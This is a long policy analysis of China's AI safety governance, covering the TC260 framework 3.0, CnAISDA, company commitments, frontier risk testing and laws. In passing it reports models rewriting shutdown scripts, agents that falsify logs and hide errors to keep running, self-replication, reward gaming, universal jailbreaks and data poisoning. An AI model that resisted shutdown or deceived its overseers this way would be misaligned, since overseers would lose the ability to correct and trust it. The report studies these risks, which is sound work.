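In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI "has already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better versions of themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕) over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control, without saying that they will. Xue Lan of Tsinghua had gone further in July, saying that a cycle without human engineers must be avoided.

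Chinese companies are pursuing the kind of self-improving AI that the preface tells readers to watch. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The preface's call for vigilance does not require either company to slow down or tell the government about such work.

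In the principles of version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) and promises companies room to make and correct mistakes. It also promises timely action against risks to "human survival and development" and proposes to study shared norms for "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险). The principle on loss of control begins with agents whose behaviour goes out of control, which could mean something as minor as deleting the wrong folder, and ends by requiring that AI "always" remain under human control. The Shanghai Declaration had left out that requirement, but Xi had repeated it in Shanghai two months before version 3.0 appeared, so TC260 was unlikely to omit it.

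### The three appendices

The appendices are meant to help readers apply the framework. The first, three pages long in Chinese, contains principles for grading risks. TC260 introduced grading in version 2.0. The grade depends on the setting in which people use the AI, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. Higher grades should bring stronger measures. Sheehan and Singer found the 2025 system rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and noted that TC260 wanted each sector's regulators to adapt it. A bank regulator and a health ministry could therefore grade the same model differently, which is sensible if the harm depends on the use.

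The second appendix, a framework for managing the risks of agents, is new and takes up nine pages, nearly twice as many as the other two combined. It reflects work TC260 had already begun. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that, before version 3.0, the committee published a 90-page study of autonomous agents that analysed their risks by capability, starting with perception and planning. In the main text of version 3.0, TC260 sorts agents' risks into four groups: identity and permissions, planning, tool use, and memory.

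The third appendix, added in version 2.0, sets out basic principles for trustworthy AI in two pages. The first principle in that version was human control at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control".

### Grading an agent on a company's servers

Suppose a company that runs hospitals installs an AI agent to maintain its servers. The agent reads error logs, installs updates and restarts programs, and it has an administrator's password.

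The setting raises the agent's grade because these servers hold patients' records and a failure could delay treatment. The same agent would rate lower on an online shoe shop's servers. Its level of intelligence also raises the grade, since it plans and carries out a series of steps, whereas a chatbot would only suggest commands to a technician. Scale is less certain. One hospital company is a small user, but if two thousand hospitals buy the agent from one supplier, a single flaw could shut all of them down. An assessor would probably give the agent a high grade on the first two dimensions alone, and a higher one if the supplier's other customers count. Whether they count is open to dispute, and the supplier would have good reason to present each customer as a separate, small deployment.

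A high grade calls for strong measures. The most concrete Chinese list of such measures is in a separate guide to AI assistant safety, which Xinhua's website wrote in June 2026 with CAICT (the industry ministry's think tank) and others. The table matches measures from that guide, as Xinhua's website describes them, to TC260's four groups of agent risks.

| Risk in version 3.0 | What could happen at the hospital company | Matching measure |
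|---|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | A thief steals the agent's password and copies patients' records | Give the agent only the permissions it needs |
| Planning | Told to free up disk space, the agent deletes the backups | A person approves dangerous actions first |
| Use of tools | The agent installs a plug-in that an attacker has altered | Route tools through a controlled gateway and run them in isolation |
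| Memory | An attacker plants a false instruction that the agent follows weeks later | Encrypt the memory, separate sessions and block tampering |

The guide's five levels measure how well a product protects itself, while TC260 grades how dangerous a use is. An assistant at the first level meets basic industry requirements, and one at the fifth has several layers of defence against persistent attackers and keeps records that an auditor can trace. The hospital company would use TC260's grade to decide how much protection it needs and the guide to choose a product. The guide also requires strict isolation of patients' data in health care. Its test methods include attempts to break into the system, so a buyer does not have to rely only on the supplier's claims.

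If the agent still misbehaves, the hospital company needs a way to stop it and repair the damage. Under the May 2026 joint opinions on agents, according to Reuters, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should make the final decisions. TC260's one-click control would be useful here, provided the company keeps the switch on a separate system that the agent cannot access. Otherwise, an agent with an administrator's password could rewrite an ordinary shutdown script, as some models described in TC260's boxed passage did.

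### Weak points

Several of the countermeasures only restate the problem as an instruction. In version 2.0, TC260 acknowledged that flaws can spread from open-weight models to the products built on them, but said only that assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying, though they credit TC260 for acknowledging the risk at all. A developer would need to know which flaws to test for, how often, and what to do about copies already downloaded. In version 3.0, TC260 admits that developers of open models cannot update every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit safety rules that one company designs in private. Both criticisms are accurate, and the second also suits China, whose leading companies release open models while their main American competitors do not.

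The grading system has a gap for frontier AI. A model still in the laboratory has no application and no users, so two of the three dimensions barely apply. Yet a model might copy itself or break into another system at that stage, as the incidents in TC260's own text show. The remaining dimension, level of intelligence, could cover the gap if TC260 tied it to test results, such as success in carrying out a cyberattack without help. None of the three dimensions sets a capability threshold at which a developer must delay or cancel a release. The scientists who met in London in April 2026 wanted such thresholds for cyber capabilities, and Shanghai AI Lab's own framework for developers includes red lines.

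In *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (2026), the Chinese engineers Jia Kun, Zhang Yuxin, Chen Jiyun and colleagues also argue that existing risk-grading schemes for large language models are fragmented and that governance lags behind the risks. They propose a standard "risk label card" for each real incident, which AI tools and human experts would fill in together. Assessors would then score the risk as high, medium or low using an adapted version of DREAD, a software security method that considers factors such as how much damage an attack does and how easily someone can repeat it. This method deals with problems that have already occurred better than TC260's three dimensions do. It would be less help with a first loss of control, because there would be no earlier case to put on a card.

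#### Who checks?

TC260 divides responsibility among government, companies, industry bodies and the public, but this list of roles doesn't identify who would stop a dangerous model. According to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, government departments improve rules and standards and monitor risks, while companies build safety into each stage from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes three layers of assessment, in which a company tests itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators recheck or make spot checks. The design is reasonable, and Chinese regulators already have experience of checking chatbots before launch, but a dangerous model that can detect testing could pass all three layers if they use similar tests.

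Officials are fairly open about how much remains to be done. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at CAC's technical centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional testing for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components, and weak safety guardrails in models. These tests are basic, and testing for deception or self-replication is much harder.

The framework also does little to show which risks come first. Version 2.0 listed nearly thirty, and Sheehan and Singer asked how the Party would choose among them, given that most of its binding rules had stemmed from its wish to control political content. CAICT did rank risks in its 2025 report, using measures that included the severity of harm. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT acknowledged loss of control but gave it medium-to-low priority for governance. CAICT belongs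 to a different ministry and made this ranking a year before TC260 published its passage on models that resist shutdown, but it helps set AI standards and did not then consider loss of control urgent.

### The standards that followed

The usual reply to these criticisms is that a framework is meant to guide later standards, which will supply the details. The standards plan and labelling rules that followed version 1.0 partly support this. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading risks. If that standard defined "level of intelligence" in measurable terms, it would remove much of the vagueness in the first appendix.

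On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. They explain how to classify, grade and respond to security incidents. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, called them a foundation for emergency response but noted that they do not explicitly address frontier risks. A company could still follow them if its agent broke into another firm's network, because that would be an ordinary security incident. If a model copied itself to unknown servers, responders would need more specialised instructions, including how to find the copies.

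After TC260 formed its AI safety working group, WG9, Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China suggested watching whether and when the group would update the standards plan, which dates from January 2025, before agents became common products. This is a good test because the plan names the standards that drafters will work on. TC260 has dropped frontier risks from one document to the next before, as it did in its 2024 draft standard on generative AI.

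In November 2026, Bloomberg and other outlets reported that China was preparing a broad set of AI safety standards, covering systems from development to deployment and partly addressing the possibility that AI could escape human control. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), an automated digest of those reports, found no timetable or number of planned standards in them.

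## China's AI safety association, company commitments and risk testing

China now has several institutions that can test frontier AI models, and its leading AI companies have publicly promised to manage the risks of their models. But none of these institutions is known to have the power to make a company hold back a dangerous model, and as of June 2026, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published rules for holding one back themselves.

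### A network launched in Paris

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that other governments began setting up in November 2023. Xue Lan of Tsinghua introduced it in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members. Three are academic institutions (Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences), three are state-backed laboratories (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute), and two are think tanks under the industry ministry (CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, or CCID).

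CCID's membership is surprising because it had played little part in international debates about AI. It provides research and support services to government and industry, and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggest in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* that CCID may handle the association's administration, or that it may represent development interests among members concerned mostly with safety.

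The people behind the association had been warning about advanced AI for some time. Besides Xue, they include Fu Ying and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng has warned the UN Security Council that AI could lead to human extinction. Yao told WAIC in 2024 that people had found a way to create a species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

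They wanted a Chinese institute once Britain and the United States had theirs, but so did several other groups. During 2024, new institutes appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a national one. The government avoided choosing between existing institutions by linking them in a network. Canada, France and India organised their institutes in a similar way. Singer and colleagues add that the arrangement gives the Party more freedom over how to regulate. A new agency with orders to test frontier models would have immediately raised the question of how to regulate, at a time when the leadership was pressing companies to develop and spread AI quickly.

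At the launch, the founders called for scientific agreement on red lines and for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. The English version of their text also proposes "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the Chinese version has only "early warning" (预警). The difference matters because a threshold, unlike a warning, requires a test and a result that counts as too dangerous.

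Since then CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. In July 2025 it organised WAIC's first plenary session on safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Huo Fupeng, who runs an innovation centre at the NDRC, said the association's members had set it up with government support. According to Concordia AI, no official had publicly confirmed this before.

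A year later CnAISDA held a closed-door evening session at the same conference for more than 70 people, including science officials from foreign embassies and delegates from Britain, the United States and India. Speakers presented safety benchmarks and a "maturity model" for safety capability, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the three main dangers of frontier AI. The organisers' account mentions no agreement to test a model together.

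### CnAISDA and the British institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 as a new government body and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. It has little in common with China's AI safety association except that both work on AI safety.

| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | None of its own as of October 2025 | More than 100 full-time staff at its founding |
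| Budget | None of its own as of October 2025 | £50 million a year at its founding |
| Access to models | None of its own; some members test models | Tests developers' models and works with them on safeguards |
| Legal powers | None known | Early access came from companies' voluntary agreement |

CnAISDA has a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and in 2025 its website existed only in English. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) call the association more of an engagement platform than the "AI safety supervision system" that the Party promised at the Third Plenum.

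The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AISI illustrates what staff and access make possible. The institute's testers found universal jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tried. When they compared two models released six months apart, a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long to find in one as in the other. A developer can use a result like that to decide which safeguards to keep.

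CnAISDA's members do some comparable work under their own names. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy all test models for content that the state dislikes and, in some cases, for dangerous knowledge such as how to make chemical weapons. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

CnAISDA and the British institute differ less in legal power than in funding. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that some AI companies agreed at the Bletchley summit to let the British institute test models before release, so its access initially depended on their consent. CAC, by contrast, can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but its checks deal mainly with content, and CnAISDA has no known part in them.

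### What the companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, endorsed the AI Safety Commitments launched by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body for which CAICT is the secretariat. Signatories promised to maintain safety teams, test models, protect data, secure their hardware and software, be open about their models' limits, and research frontier safety, especially for agents and robots.

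The full wording is less demanding than this list suggests. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reposted CAICT's text from the following July, in which the first five commitments are unchanged. A company must attack its own models to look for weaknesses before each release or update. For large models, it should concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, health care, finance and law. A company could do all of this without checking whether its model helps someone grow a dangerous virus. Each company also sets its own "risk baselines", which should be "realistic" in the English text and "suited to actual needs" (符合实际需求) in the Chinese.

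The main omission from the Chinese commitments is that they contain no red lines and no promise to stop if risks are too high. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from around the world agreed to define thresholds for severe risks and to publish frameworks explaining what they would do on reaching one. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not reduce enough, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. The Chinese text covers data and infrastructure in more detail and includes a line on safety measures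 for open-source releases.

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, though the organisers had approached others. Two more Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed on the sidelines of the Paris summit in February 2025.

#### The renewal in 2025

CAICT and its partners relaunched the Chinese commitments at CnAISDA's plenary in July 2025. They added a seventh, on international cooperation, and rewrote the sixth. Companies now promised to assess the risk that people would abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse "in high-risk scenarios". The commitments define neither phrase. Both concern abuse by people, so they do not cover a model that escapes its developer's control. The new version also dropped references to agents and robots. Five more companies, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms firm ZTE, joined the original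 17.

Whether DeepSeek took part in this second round is disputed. Elmgren and colleagues call it "conspicuously absent". A reader commented on their article that the supposed second round was only a plan for future work, which no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just reported how it was carrying out the first round's commitments. Concordia AI described the five newcomers as joining the original group, which had included DeepSeek. DeepSeek's absence from the relaunch is therefore weak evidence that it had withdrawn.

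#### Have they kept their word?

CAICT asked signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's published frameworks as examples of how to assess risk. The result was a website with short summaries of 43 practices, which Concordia AI found too generic to show what any one company does. CAICT has since said it will use disclosure, testing and verification to get companies to carry out the commitments. Verification would be a real improvement, provided CAICT published the results for each company.

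The Seoul promise is easier to check because it commits signatories to publishing a framework. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled it, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Zhipu had still not published a framework in June 2026, two years after signing.

The voluntary commitments may matter more as a precursor to regulation. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same industry alliance produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge that, according to Singer, became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this pattern holds, the sixth commitment is the most important to follow, because it is vague and a regulator would have to define "frontier field".

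### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab has proposed the kind of thresholds that the companies left out. In 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability, like a line that rises equally along both axes of a graph. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) adds a "yellow line" that a model crosses before it reaches a red one. Models below the yellow line need only basic tests, while those above it need stricter checks. The idea draws partly on the work of the American developer Anthropic, whose scaling policy the yellow line is meant to complement.

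In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI turned this into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for developers of general-purpose models. It covers seven risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research and development that runs without human control
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The two lines create three zones. A model in the green zone has crossed neither line, so its developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen safeguards and restrict how people use the model. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, release or both.

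*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents" as one red line for biology. Developers would check for this with two existing benchmarks, WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge useful for biological weapons, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biological research. High scores on both would show that a model knows a lot of relevant biology, but not that it could help an untrained person get closer to acquiring or spreading such agents. A trial with human volunteers would be better evidence, but no company in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey had run one on its flagship model. In practice, someone at the company would have to judge whether the benchmark scores mean that the model lowers these barriers.

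The laboratory applied the framework to 18 leading models and published the results alongside it. No model crossed a red line, though some were in the yellow zone. Elmgren and colleagues regard this as a significant step for China, where testers had paid little attention to deception or weapons. They also note that the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. In later tests, the laboratory set models 17 complex hacking scenarios. It also found that corrupting as little as 1 to 5 percent of the data could make a model dishonest about unrelated subjects.

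No company has publicly adopted the framework. The closest step is a newer document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026), whose contributors are five people from Concordia AI and three from Zhipu. Zhipu's involvement is a sign of interest, but it does not bind the company to follow that document. Shanghai AI Lab trains its own models, so it could at least set an example by publishing a decision about one of them.

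### Measuring the trend

Concordia AI also runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models from 15 leading developers. It covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, the platform gives every model a risk index that combines how capable the model is of causing harm with how well it behaves in safety tests. The index can therefore rise when a model becomes more capable, even if its safeguards are no worse.

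The first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Over the preceding year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemical risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen family peaked early in cyberattack risk and then improved.

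In its report on the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a request, but nobody has an equally reliable way to train a model not to deceive its testers. Chinese developers have also had years of practice with refusals, because the law requires their chatbots to refuse political questions.

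Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The rise fits the jump in hacking ability that other testers saw in 2026. The models had not necessarily become several times as dangerous, because an index is not a probability of disaster and a new version of a test can change the scores by itself.

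Concordia AI is also not fully independent of Zhipu, since it monitors leading developers' models and writes safety guidance with Zhipu's staff. CAICT provides a partial check. It has tested Chinese models repeatedly since April 2024, and its 2026 round includes an assessment of how autonomously AI writes code. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* ranks CAICT well ahead of two other Chinese testing programmes for regular updates, and credits the industry alliance with getting companies to take part. However, CAICT answers to a ministry that also promotes the industry, so it has its own reasons to be lenient.

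### Inside the companies

The harshest assessment of Chinese developers comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI. Twice a year it asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies. The seven panellists in 2026 included Zeng Yi, one of CnAISDA's leading figures. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud a D-minus and DeepSeek an F, while the best grade was Anthropic's C-plus. Zhipu and DeepSeek both got a D the previous winter.

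All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, and none had published a safety framework. The panel thought their marks largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative, and described leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity". It praised Zhipu for building some safety research into its products and making some preparations for incidents and for risks from its internal use of AI. It also praised Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and reviewers thought the company had dealt properly with an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

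These grades depend on what a company publishes or tells the institute. Zhipu answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so some of their low marks may reflect secrecy instead of neglect. Outsiders cannot easily tell the difference, which is a reason to want published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's earlier *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited Zhipu with sharing more about how it assesses risk, so Zhipu's lower grade in 2026 does not mean it had done nothing.

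The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and several Chinese companies have changed their practice since. In September, Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, meaning that the developer gives the model to some users first, or opens up its functions gradually, so it can find problems before everyone has access. In October, it reported that ByteDance had created a safety department and that DeepSeek was working to stop its agents from gaming their training rewards. It also reported limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for offensive hacking, though there is no evidence that Kimi K3's sandbox incident in August prompted them.

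These are better signs than another pledge would be, because each requires a company to commit staff, accept delays or lose customers. They are also recent and easy to reverse. A safety department is most useful if its head can delay a launch, and ByteDance has not shown that the head of its new department can do so.

### Is it mostly for show?

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives two different impressions of the conference. Alvin Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with the rules. People close to the regulators told him that safety meant security and control of information. He heard comparatively little about biological or chemical misuse, and loss of control was largely missing from the laboratories' priorities. Paul Triolo saw a maturing network in which Shanghai builds the tools for testing models and Beijing's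 institutes work out which risks to test for. He argues that foreigners were wrong to keep looking for a single Chinese safety institute.

Graylin and Triolo can both be right, since Graylin was mainly describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was describing researchers. CnAISDA looks most like display, with its English website, its meetings for foreigners and its lack of staff. The testing seems more serious. CAICT has run its tests for more than two years with Chinese companies taking part, which would be unlikely if the aim were to impress foreigners. Concordia AI's first risk report made American models look safer than Chinese ones, which a publicity exercise for Chinese AI would probably have avoided. Shanghai AI Lab's tests for deception and self-replication go well beyond what developers need to do to satisfy censors.

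Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip controls make safety worse, because companies short of computing power test their models less thoroughly. They are partly right, since long tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power. But a company with enough computing power to train a frontier model also has enough to test it, and a chip shortage does not prevent any company from publishing a safety framework.

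Triolo himself identifies the more serious weakness, which is Shanghai AI Lab's uncertain authority over developers. The lab has the engineers and tools to examine a frontier model properly, but there is little public evidence that it can require Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek to provide one before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. It also builds competing models, which gives those companies a good reason to refuse it access.

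## Party directives, binding rules and draft AI laws

China's leaders have repeatedly told officials to prepare for serious AI risks, but no law or regulation in force in late 2026 required developers to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. The binding rules mostly cover what AI services show the public and how they affect people. In November 2026 the government promised to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, and scholars' drafts of such a law differ considerably in how they treat frontier models.

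### Orders from the leadership

The Third Plenum's July 2024 Decision gave AI safety supervision only one clause. The official study materials, which Xi and other Politburo Standing Committee members co-edited, expanded on it. They emphasise "forward looking prevention" and reducing the risks as far as possible, as Ng describes.

Two follow-ups came in February 2025. On the 25th, the government replaced its 2005 National Emergency Response Plan with a new version that listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics, cybersecurity and financial anomalies. Three days later, the Politburo held a study session on "constructing a safer China" and classed AI risk under public security, along with disasters, industrial accidents, and food and drug safety. Concordia AI expected more concrete measures to follow. The listing gives emergency officials a reason to monitor AI,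 but they would still need guidance on which signs of danger to look for in a model.

At another Politburo session in April 2025, Xi asked for faster work on AI laws, policies and ethical rules, and for a system of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260 issued guidelines on AI emergencies that September. They sort incidents into four levels according to the importance of the affected service or data, the business loss and the social harm. One example of the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Companies should report significant incidents to regulators, according to AI Safety in China, but the law firm MoFo describes such TC260 practice guides as practical guidance, not binding regulation.

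The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, repeats the call for AI laws and asks officials to work out how developers, operators and users should share responsibility. It also proposes regulatory sandboxes and "trigger-based supervision" (触发式监管), according to ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Under that approach, regulators generally leave a new business alone until it crosses a line they have set. This could work well for frontier AI if the trigger were a test result, such as a model's success at hacking, but it could work badly if the trigger were an accident.

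State Security Minister Chen Yixin made the most recent high-level appeal, in a CAC magazine in September 2026. He called for a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, stronger security reviews, and faster legislation covering AI research and development as well as use. The last request could matter because the main Chinese rules on generative AI exempt research. But Chen's concerns were mostly those of a security service. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports his warnings about hostile forces spreading political rumours, foreign spies collecting data, and Chinese users entering sensitive information into foreign AI products. He also warned of cyberattacks, which are a frontier risk, but in this account he did not mention biological weapons or AI escaping control. Officials could satisfy much of his appeal through more censorship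 and counter-espionage, without any new testing of Chinese frontier models.

### Taking a chatbot to market

The Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, set the main legal obligations for a Chinese company that offers the public a chatbot built on its own large language model. The final text covers only services open to the public and leaves out research and development, as Teng (2023) reported for Agence France-Presse. The measures therefore do not apply while a company is training a model and using it only internally. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, said this might mean Beijing saw itself in an AI race.

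Before launch, the company must carry out a security assessment. TC260's February 2024 document, which the 2025 standard builds on, explains how. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering the 31 listed risks and tests the chatbot on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a set of questions the chatbot should refuse, and the chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of those sampled. A third set contains questions the chatbot should answer, including some on Chinese history and politics. The chatbot may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so the company cannot pass by making it avoid politics altogether.

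Next, the company files its results and details of its model with CAC, whose officials review them and test the chatbot before letting it launch. The company must also label what the chatbot produces, with a visible notice for users and a hidden mark in each file's data. If the chatbot generates illegal content after launch, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the problem.

| Step | Would it detect help with a bioweapon? | Would it detect deception? |
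|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and content tests | Possibly, if the company asks about weapons under the heading of terrorism | No, because testers judge answers to set questions |
| CAC's filing and tests | Only if officials happen to ask, and then only for the requests they try | No |
| Labelling | No | No |
| Correcting illegal output after launch | Only once somebody notices and reports it | Only once somebody notices and reports it |

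Even a correct refusal shows only that the chatbot turns down a blunt request. A determined user could still split the work into innocent-looking laboratory questions or use a known trick to get around the refusal. To find out how much the model could help someone make a weapon, the company would need biologists to test it with its safeguards switched off.

CAICT found a similar weakness when it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu in 2025. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 percent of more advanced trick prompts, according to AI Safety in China. The results show that these developers' experience of training chatbots to refuse political questions had not made their coding models safe from misuse. They do not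 show that CAC's filing failed, because open-source coding models may not have gone through it. CAICT observed that foreign tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests emphasise compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

Deception is even harder to find with a list of questions. Researchers from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state-owned operator China Mobile tested for it by giving ten leading models tasks they could finish only by doing something malicious. Some agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid their errors so they could keep running. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the ten models misbehaved more than 65 percent of the time. The researchers could see this behavior because they followed each agent through a whole task, which CAC's content tests do not require.

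Because CAC can block a launch, it could require companies to test their models for deception and self-replication, using tests like Shanghai AI Lab's. This could be done through a revised standard, without a new law, but CAC would need staff who could judge the results.

### Rules that took effect in 2026

#### The Cybersecurity Law

In October 2025, the legislature made its first revision to the Cybersecurity Law since the law took effect in 2017, adding an article on AI that has been in force since January 2026. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Legislators placed it in the chapter on support and promotion, which describes what the government will do. AI Safety in China concludes that the article gives developers no new duties and does not directly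 address risks such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. A company would not violate the article by releasing an untested model, though an agency could later cite it as a basis for stricter rules.

#### Ethics reviews

Ethics reviews come closest to regulating frontier AI before deployment. In April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued final measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they begin. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version removed this qualifier. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by outside experts. Under the science ministry's general ethics rules of 2023, those projects included highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

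A serious committee could use this procedure to question a plan to train an AI that improves itself. But the company appoints the committee, and the measures do not specify a level of hacking or biological ability at which the committee must reject a plan. A company may also hire a third-party centre to do the first review. CAICT plans to help write the supporting standards and is considering opening such a centre, so a lot will depend on whether CAICT treats dangerous capabilities as an ethical question.

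#### Humanlike companions

CAC and four other agencies wrote much more specific rules for AI companions, in force since 15 July 2026. The rules cover services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", but not tutoring bots or office assistants. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or family members. They need a parent's consent for users under 14 and must offer different modes for different age groups.

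The December 2025 draft would have required a human employee to take over the conversation in a crisis, such as when a user is considering suicide. The final version instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and a call to a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China had expected the agencies to drop requirements that companies would struggle to meet at scale. The agencies issued detailed rules on this danger less than four months after publishing the draft, which shows they can move quickly when they agree on a harm and can describe it plainly.

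#### Agents

The main text on AI agents is the joint opinions of May 2026, which rank below a regulation. According to The Straits Times, CAC and its partners list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system flaws. The newspaper describes what the guidelines "require" of developers, but opinions set no penalty of their own.

Geopolitechs notes that the drafters also emphasised "indigenous controllability", meaning that Chinese agents should run on open-source software, domestic operating systems and compatible chips. This is different from control over an agent's behaviour, since an agent could meet that aim and still ignore its user's instructions.

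### The Supreme People's Court on liability

Chinese law can also influence developers by making them pay for harm. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion on AI disputes, whose 24 articles cover issues from cloned voices to self-driving cars. The opinion is a judicial policy document, so it creates no new law and lacks the status of a formal interpretation, but courts across the country will follow it in practice, according to the lawyer Sarah Zhao in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

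Unless another law provides otherwise, someone harmed by AI must prove that the developer, provider or user was at fault to hold them liable. Under the Supreme People's Court's *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, and what its makers did, or could technically have done, to prevent harm. The court also asks judges to distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones and open models from closed ones, because their risks spread differently and their makers have different degrees of control.

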